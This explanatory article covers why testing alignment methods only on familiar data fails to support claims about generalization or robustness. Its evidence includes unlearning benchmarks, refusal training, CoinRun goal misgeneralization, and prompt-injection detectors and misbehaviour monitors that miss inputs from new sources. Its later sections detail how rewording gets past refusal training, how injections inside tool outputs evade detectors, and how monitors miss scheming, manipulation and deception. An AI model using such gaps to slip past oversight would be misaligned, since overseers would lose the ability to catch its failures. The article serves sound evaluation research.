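# Testing Only on Familiar Data When an Alignment Claim Is About Generalization or Robustness

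## What is an in-distribution test, and when is it the wrong test?

An in-distribution test measures an AI system on new examples drawn from the same sources, formats and situations as its training data. This is the standard test in machine learning, and it is the right one for many purposes. It becomes the wrong test when researchers use it to support a claim that a method will also work on unfamiliar inputs, in untested settings, or against someone trying to defeat it. Such claims are common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

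### Training data and the random split

A modern AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on a set of examples, called the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs come closer to the wanted ones. Developers first train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, on an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of additional data to suit it to a task or change its behaviour.

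Much alignment work changes models at this later stage. Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning means removing certain knowledge from a trained model. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. Other methods leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a classifier that flags harmful prompts or bad model behaviour. A detector may use text or the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

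To find out whether training worked, researchers need to test the model on examples it was not trained on, because it may have memorised the training examples. They usually shuffle one pool of examples and set part of it aside. Careful teams set aside two parts, a validation set for choosing among methods and a test set that they don't use to make any choices. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, come already split this way.

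Because the shuffling assigns examples to the two sides of the split at random, the sides resemble each other in every respect, including the websites the text came from and the habits of the people who labelled it. This makes the test in-distribution. Its score is an unbiased estimate of how the system will do on more examples from that pool, but it doesn't guarantee similar performance on any other pool.

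Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* how scores on GLUE, a suite of natural language processing tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, many studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed when the genre, topic or form of the task changed. Some had relied on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the model is meant to learn.

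### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a team builds a harmful-prompt detector using examples posted on three websites. If the team claims only that the detector works on other prompts from those websites, a random split is the right test.

If the team claims that it also works on prompts from other websites, that claim is about generalization and needs an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples that differ from the training data in a stated way. The difference must be stated because no test can cover unfamiliar data in general. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. The standard way to build an out-of-distribution test is with a held-out condition, which is a whole source, format, setting or attack type that the team keeps out of both training and method selection. Here, the team could leave one of the three websites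 untouched until the end.

A claim about robustness concerns what happens when someone tries to break the method, and an attacker does not pick prompts at random. A detector that misses one prompt in ten thousand has an excellent average, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly. The claim therefore needs an adversarial test, in which someone searches for inputs or changes to the model that make the method fail. The most informative version is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Its result is hard to interpret without the attack budget, meaning the data, computation, access and number of attempts the attacker had.

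Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of malicious-prompt detectors, treats distribution shift and adversarial pressure as separate axes and tests of the two as complementary. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), however, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define robustness broadly, as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, of which deliberate attacks are only one. Readers who see "robust" in a plan should check which sense the researcher means, because only the narrow sense, resistance to attacks, always requires a test with an attacker.

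Random splits can still be the right choice. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from four decades and concluded that the split determines which form of generalization an evaluation measures, and that the right split depends on the evaluation's purpose. In-distribution scores are also useful for comparison. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, reports them alongside scores on shifted data. Where there is enough data, it also trains a model on the new domain to check whether a drop comes from the shift or from the new domain being harder.

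### Two plans with the wrong test

A researcher wants to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a language model. She will apply an unlearning method, then measure accuracy on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. She will also measure accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. If the WMDP score falls to the level of guessing and the MMLU score barely drops, she will conclude that the knowledge is gone.

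Her measurements are quite normal. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the same two, scoring forgetting by the drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, but it describes the target as suppression of a capability, a more modest conclusion than hers. In *Position*, which argues against loose use of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) similarly say that a lower WMDP score shows what the model outputs when asked in one way.

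In-distribution tests are still useful. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, match each kind of unlearning test to a threat. They match direct prompting to regular use, where the concern is how often a model unintentionally reveals information it was meant to unlearn. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also keeps output tests for measuring what a model reveals to someone who sees only its answers, but rejects them as the sole sign of success.

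A fall in accuracy does not, by itself, indicate whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Kaleem (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving the answers while keeping the lower layers frozen, so the facts were still encoded in those layers. Kaleem also trained other copies that never saw the facts. Both groups rarely named the right city, and did so at about the same rate. On a scale where 1 means that the answers separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means that they do no better than a coin toss, the original questions scored 0.52 to 0.55 and paraphrased questions 0.51 to 0.58. The experiment used tiny models and one-word facts, so it does not show how often real unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing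 it.

Sometimes the suppression fails even when a question is only reworded. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), error rates were high on the questions used for unlearning but dropped sharply on differently phrased questions about the same claims. Rephrasing can therefore expose hidden knowledge, although Kaleem's models show that suppression that survives rephrasing does not prove removal. A claim of removal needs a stronger test, such as a relearning test, which briefly trains the unlearned model further to see whether the knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats better benchmark results as evidence of better suppression, not as a guarantee of deletion.

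In the other plan, a researcher collects 5,000 harmful requests, trains a model to refuse 4,000 of them, and keeps the remaining 1,000 for testing. If the model refuses nearly all of the 1,000, he will report that it is safe.

A good result would show that the training had an effect and that the model had done more than memorise 4,000 requests. It would not show which features of the requests the model had learned to respond to. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal and, for comparison, with one fixed sentence that was fluent but unrelated to the request. Within roughly 100 training steps, the model reproduced either target almost perfectly on both training and held-out harmful prompts. So a model can pass a held-out split by attaching a stock reply to a familiar kind of prompt, and that reply may not appear when the prompt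 looks different. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models which refused nearly every direct request often complied after a simple change of wording.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken refusals, handles the same kind of measurement better. It first checks whether refusal behaviour changed on the fine-tuning data, which it calls an "in-distribution manipulation check". It uses this check only to confirm that the intervention had an effect, and it tests separately, on three held-out benchmarks, whether the change carried over to harmful requests.

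### Familiar in one respect, new in another

A test can be in-distribution in some respects and not others, so calling it "in-distribution" is incomplete without specifying which. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training pictures show forks with three to five tines, a picture of one of those forks from a held-out angle is still thoroughly familiar. A fork with six tines has a new number of tines but is familiar in material, shape and lighting. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is new in almost every respect.

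For alignment methods, the features that usually matter are source, wording, format, setting and attacker. A test can be familiar in some of these and new in others, as in a follow-up experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. They added refusals of reworded requests to the fine-tuning data of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and then tested it on 50 other requests reworded in the same way. The success rate of the rewording attack fell from 74% to 24% with the smallest share of refusal data, and to 2% or less with larger shares. Because the requests were new but the type of rewording was familiar, the result supports a claim about new requests in that form. It doesn't show whether the training also works against other types of rewording.

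Even when a whole dataset is held out, the test can be more familiar than it seems. Fomin had two very similar datasets of plainly worded harmful requests. Accuracy on them averaged 71.1% when each was held out in turn and the other stayed in training, but fell to 44.6% when both were held out. Holding out only one made the test data new in source but not in type of request. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in outside data, the same change lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so nobody could have guessed in advance which kind of familiarity had been helping.

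### How the flaw differs from leakage

This problem can be mistaken for leakage, a better-known problem in which information about the test examples reaches the training process. Leakage can occur when the same example appears in both the training and test sets, or when a researcher selects features using the whole dataset. It is usually called contamination when benchmark questions appear in a language model's training data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) reports leakage in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields.

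Cleaning up the split fixes this kind of leakage, but the test can still be too familiar for the claim. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning over small artificial worlds, is a clean in-distribution test. It hides the test worlds from the model and discards any that is equivalent to a world in the prompt. It also makes the test worlds with the same generator and keeps them within the same range of difficulty, so the paper accurately describes the result as measuring generalization under "distributional match rather than distribution shift".

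Kapoor and Narayanan define "leakage" broadly enough to include a test set that does not come from the distribution the scientific claim is about. One of their cases is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had different observations of the same patients in training and test. By this definition, testing only on familiar data is also a type of leakage. Distinguishing it from duplication between training and test data is still useful, because deduplication doesn't fix a test that uses only familiar data. That requires different test data or a narrower claim.

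Leakage and a mismatch between test and claim also differ in when a reader can catch them. When Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, they found leakage that nobody could have spotted without the code and the data. A mismatch is usually visible in the plan. A reviewer who knows what the method trains on, what the test contains and what the researcher intends to conclude can imagine the best possible result and ask whether the conclusion might still be false. In the unlearning plan, the best result is accuracy at the level of guessing, which a model could score with the facts still hidden inside it. In the refusal plan, it is 1,000 refusals out of 1,000, which a model could achieve by giving a stock reply to familiar phrasing.

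A bad result in either experiment would refute its claim, since a model that complies with the very kind of request it was trained to refuse is certainly not safe. But as the experiments are designed now, even a good result would not establish either claim.

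## Why can a good score on familiar data say little about unfamiliar data?

A system's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, so it can change even when the system doesn't. If a team tests on one mix and makes a claim about another, the rate it measured may differ from the rate its claim is about.

### Two failure rates

Call the distribution of test examples P. It gives every possible example, meaning an input together with its right answer, some probability of turning up in the test. Call the distribution of examples that the system will meet in use Q. Score each example with a loss of 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. The expected failure rate under P is the average loss over an endless supply of test-like examples:

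R_P(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the system, x an input, y the right answer and ℓ the loss. R_Q is the same average over Q. Claims about generalization are claims about R_Q. (An attacker, in effect, gets to choose Q.)

A finite test only estimates R_P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the failure rate on n independent examples is within about 1.36/√n of R_P in at least 95% of tests. That is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.43 for 100,000. This bound doesn't depend on Q, so a larger test estimates R_P more precisely but leaves R_Q as uncertain as before.

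A test that finds no failures puts a tighter limit on the true failure rate. If that rate were p, the chance of passing 1,000 prompts in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 1,000. The general version is called the "rule of three" and says that after 0 failures in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a refusal test, so that R_P is below about 0.3%. Suppose also that 5% of the requests in actual use are of a kind absent from the test, perhaps in another language, and that the model fails on 60% of those. The overall failure rate can then be as high as

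R_Q = 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 3.3%

This is about eleven times the limit the test seemed to set. A million prompts without a failure would bring the limit on R_P below 0.0003%, but R_Q would still be 3%. The 5% and the 60% are invented, but no result on the original kind of prompt could have ruled them out.

### Bounds on the gap

To say anything about R_Q from R_P, one needs to know how P and Q are related. For any loss between 0 and 1,

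|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probability of a set of examples under P and its probability under Q, taken over all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound holds because the examples on which the system fails are one such set, so their probability cannot differ between P and Q by more than TV. In the refusal example, TV is 5%, and the bound allows R_Q to reach 5.3%. The model would come very close to that if it failed on every request of the new kind.

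When the overlap is small, the bound is useless because it allows a gap of nearly 100%. The overlap can also disappear for trivial reasons. If every prompt from one website ends in the same signature and no prompt from another does, the total variation distance is 1, even if the signature doesn't affect the model.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found two faults with this kind of bound. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never affect the classifiers in question. They replaced it with a distance that considers only the sets of inputs on which two of the available classifiers could disagree. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their result is

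R_Q ≤ R_P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Researchers can approximate the new distance, d, without knowing the right answers. They train a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use, and the more easily it separates them, the larger the distance. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single available classifier achieves. If λ is large, no available classifier does well on both, so researchers cannot expect training on P alone to produce one that works on Q.

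So unlabelled data from the new setting helps, but it isn't enough, because λ depends on the correct labels there. For classifiers as flexible as modern neural networks, the omitted sampling term is also very large unless the sample is very large. The theorem is more useful for identifying what a claim of transfer assumes than for calculating a failure rate.

### Many rules fit the same data

Even if some classifier does well on both familiar and unfamiliar data, training may return a different one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about the same on held-out familiar data.

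One example they give is a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate that difference but not β or D separately. Many pairs of values fit the observed cases equally well, yet the resulting forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary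 images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

They found a similar pattern in language. One hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of whether sentences have similar meanings. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between a version's judgements and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Anyone who tests a single trained model on familiar data is testing one of many possible versions, and the score may not show how that version differs from the others on unfamiliar data.

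*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates unintended rules with a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or judge by position. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so no in-distribution test can show which one the network learned. The network learned to judge by position, and it did no better than guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere.

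One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. Detectors of harmful prompts can similarly pick up cues about which source a training prompt came from.

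D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may learn a shortcut. Sometimes the shortcut carries information that the model can't get otherwise. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, using knowledge that isn't in the photograph, so the classifier with the best score on familiar data has to use the ink. In other cases, the intended features would be enough, but nothing in the data leads training to favor them over the shortcut. A higher score on familiar data can make the first problem worse and may be unrelated to the second.

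Later work examined why models so often learn the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that this can happen even on easy tasks where one would expect a model to succeed, and traced it to geometric and statistical skews that the misleading correlation creates in the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that trained models handle the examples that fit a shortcut with one shared rule and fit the exceptions more or less individually. A small fixed change to the inputs therefore flips predictions on the exceptions far more often than on the other examples. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and give them more weight in training. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-served group rose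 from 57.3% to 80.8%.

Such repairs work only if the training data contains information they can use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested a method that compares several training environments and discards features whose link to the answer varies between them. When the shortcut was equally strong in every environment, there was no variation to detect, and the method behaved like ordinary training. Larger models still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process both images and text on examples of misleading correlations. The more kinds of correlation the training covered, the better the models did on kinds they had not seen, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell.

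### CoinRun

A shortcut can also determine what a system appears to be trying to do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They used CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game.

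In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it seemed to be using them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and for that reason they consider it potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence.

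The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in training, the rules "go to the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" would all have earned the same reward. To separate the last two, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So two parts of the same system had learned different wrong rules, both consistent with everything in training.

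The agent still responded to the coin, missing it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let an agent keep learning on the unfamiliar levels without any information about reward, and that agent also learned to pursue the coin.

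The first two remedies work only if someone notices that the coin's position never varies. Testing on any number of extra levels from the original generator would not have helped, however much their layouts differed, because the coin would have been on the right in all of them.

### When familiar accuracy does predict unfamiliar accuracy

A sceptic might reply that these problems usually don't arise in practice, and there is good evidence for that. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%.

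For many shifts, plotting each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data gave almost a straight line. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, familiar accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the dataset. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years, judged by the worst-performing region. Accuracy usually dropped on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar training data moved it along the line. When this pattern holds, the model with the best familiar score is also the best on the new data.

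Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical example of how such a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, it is then very likely that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

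where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The random push hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on P has about 87.5% on Q, and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

The line can disappear when these assumptions fail, either because someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift or because the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. Miller and colleagues checked the second prediction on real images. When they added random noise that was equally strong in every direction, familiar accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images. With noise shaped like the variation in the images themselves, it explained 93%. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from training, models with 95%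 accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%, so there was no precise line.

When models rely on shortcuts, those that score better on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on some real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, researchers who choose models by their scores on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the correlation negative.

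An overall correlation can also hide such a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. Across models, accuracy on familiar scans had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 unfamiliar scans, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of them. The correlation was also negative for a subset of about half the unfamiliar examples in a dataset of toxic online comments.

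The researchers searched for subsets with a negative correlation, and a search through enough subsets might find one by luck, so they tested each subset on models that had played no part in choosing it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The search sometimes found only a small subset. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a negative correlation contained 250 of 3,929 images.

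The line may be common in benchmarks partly because of how people build them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks do not change the shortcuts in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. A related problem affects methods that try to predict accuracy on new data without having the right answers, such as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which uses how often pairs of models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared current prediction methods and found that they fail where subgroups of the data carry strong misleading correlations.

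### Why the line does not vouch for one safety method

Even if the line held for the kind of shift that a safety researcher cares about, it might not hold for models that use a new safety method. Miller and colleagues define the property for a pair of distributions and a family of models. The same function must predict every model's performance on unfamiliar data from its performance on familiar data, to within a small error. Models that use the new method may not belong to that family.

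Some safety methods may not follow the usual trend between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. Safety methods often fine-tune a model that has already learned from other data, and Miller and colleagues found that this sometimes changes the trend. In a test on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, fine-tuned models followed a different trend from models trained from scratch, and one of the fine-tuning settings also affected it. But Miller and colleagues also note that many techniques meant to make image classifiers more robust had left them on the usual trend under several shifts in the data. Refusal training or unlearning might do the same, but results from image classifiers can't show whether they do.

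A strong correlation across a wide range of accuracies is also weak evidence about small differences at the top. Miller and colleagues found such a correlation by comparing weak models with strong ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 networks with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, and the small differences in that accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would handle corrupted images best. Candidate safety methods often score this close together, because each makes a model refuse nearly every familiar harmful request.

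A model on the line can still be unsafe. In the example with α/γ at 0.7, accuracy drops predictably from 99% to 94.8%, which means about five times as many failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on R_Q itself, which a ranking of models does not provide.

A researcher who wants to rely on the line would therefore have to show that it holds for the safety training method in question. They would need to measure a range of models, with and without the safety training, on both the familiar data and labelled data from the new setting, then check whether the safety-trained models fall on the line fitted to the others. This already requires an out-of-distribution test of the safety-trained models.

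## How much worse do detectors do on data from new sources?

With detectors, it is unusually easy to isolate how much testing on familiar data inflates a method's score. Researchers can keep the data and training procedure the same, change only how they split the data, and measure how much the score changes.

### One collection of prompts, split two ways

Fomin made this comparison with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts were plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (which try to get around a model's safety training), or prompt injections (which hide instructions in emails and other material that a model reads). The harmless prompts included business emails and everyday questions. Fomin recorded a language model's activations on each prompt, mainly using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a linear classifier, often called a probe,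 on those activations. The probe computes a learned weighted sum of the activations.

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. Each dataset therefore has prompts on both sides of every split. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes a whole dataset, trains on the others and tests on the one removed, for each dataset in turn:

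LODO_i = M(f_(D∖D_i), D_i)

Here D is the whole collection, D_i is the dataset left out, f_(D∖D_i) is the classifier trained on everything else, and M is the chosen performance measure. Fomin merged two datasets built around the same task, which left 17 rounds.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits that come with six of the datasets. When whole datasets were held out, it was 0.912, which means the classifier put about 9% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation.

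The drop also varied greatly between datasets. For the six with official test splits, accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

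The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Enron contains only harmless business emails, but the classifier trained without it flagged about one in six of them as malicious.

Part of the drop in pooled AUC may come from differences in scale between classifiers. Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds because a dataset that contains only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, and those scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers. Scale differences can't explain the whole drop, because the AUC within one held-out dataset was as low as 0.655. But they still matter in practice, since the best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, and a team facing a new source would not know which to use.

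Other models showed the same pattern. The gap in AUC was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B, although both scored above 0.99 in cross-validation. When Fomin held out a set of injections hidden in tool responses, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of them and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and five types of probe. The best type averaged an AUC of 0.918 on held-out datasets and 0.998 on familiar data. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. The choice of held-out dataset affected the results more than the type of probe did.

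### Recognising the dataset

The most likely explanation is that detectors take a shortcut by recognising where a prompt came from. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that can identify the source of one of these prompts can label it correctly without judging whether it is an attack. The source is also easy to identify. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

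These one-sided datasets can't explain the whole gap, though. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts more evenly, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out. A mixed dataset can have shortcuts too, for instance if its attacks share a style of wording that attacks in other datasets lack.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-describes a model's activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, which people can often interpret. Fomin then measured how much the classifier's weight on each feature depended on any one dataset:

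r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

Here w_j is the weight on feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum is the value for the dataset whose removal weakens the feature most. If this "retention" is close to 1, the weight doesn't depend much on any single dataset. If it is close to 0, the weight depends almost entirely on one dataset. If it is negative, removing that dataset flips the weight's sign, so the feature counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

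Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The exact share means little, because the Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Some shortcuts would be hard to spot by other means because they look like real signs of an attack. Six of the 14 on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones.

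Deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Standard remedies also did little. Fomin tried seven, including giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes, and training the classifier so that its internal features would not reveal the dataset. Their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious, so removing the first also damages the second.

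### Why holding out attack types is not enough

A team might instead hold out a type of attack but draw its training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier activation-based detector, was tested this way. This test is weak because the formatting, surrounding text and harmless examples remain familiar. Attack type also predicts difficulty poorly. When each dataset was held out in turn, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in one set of plainly harmful requests and 42.8% in another.

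The problem affects detectors that people can download and use. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors of prompt injection, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. On BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, PIGuard did best, catching 95.1% of the attacks. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA but none of the attack texts in the test, so the test measured how well it caught new attacks in familiar kinds of material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, PIGuard caught 2.1%.

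Liu also reports the reverse case, familiar attacks in unfamiliar surroundings. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts in another collection, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu put the attacks inside the output of simulated shopping tools, this training did not help. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing new ones.

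The study's best result on data from new sources fits the same explanation. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with almost no false alarms. Liu searched five of its training sources and found no attack text from either benchmark. But those sources contained instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which is how attacks appear in both benchmarks. On BIPIA, the same detector caught only 37.7%.

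Across the fifteen detectors, false-alarm rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks better than detection rates did, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.28. But false-alarm rates on ordinary text were a poor guide to those on tool outputs. One detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, so all the detection rates would probably be lower against an adaptive attacker.

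### Failures of a kind absent from training

A monitor that flags an AI model's bad behaviour in conversations may also encounter kinds of failure that its developers did not foresee. Existing monitors are hard to test for this because their training data already covers so many known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, contains seven kinds of failure that are absent from that data.

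With its threshold set so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger it, a monitor built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar failures. Among unfamiliar failures, it caught 82.7% of replies that tried to control the user, 49.9% of extremely flattering replies, 46.3% of jailbreaks and 37.1% of cases of scheming. It caught 2.8% of one kind of deception about software tools, 0.6% of another, and none of the replies containing insecure code. The average over the seven unfamiliar types is 31.3%. The paper's average is 38.8% because it includes the familiar failures.

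Feng and colleagues then added two out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how much a conversation differs from the training data rather than whether it is safe. The average over the seven rose to 39.2%, but the combined monitor also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Developers can correct such false alarms once they know about them. When the monitor used only one of these detectors, adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference data cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%.

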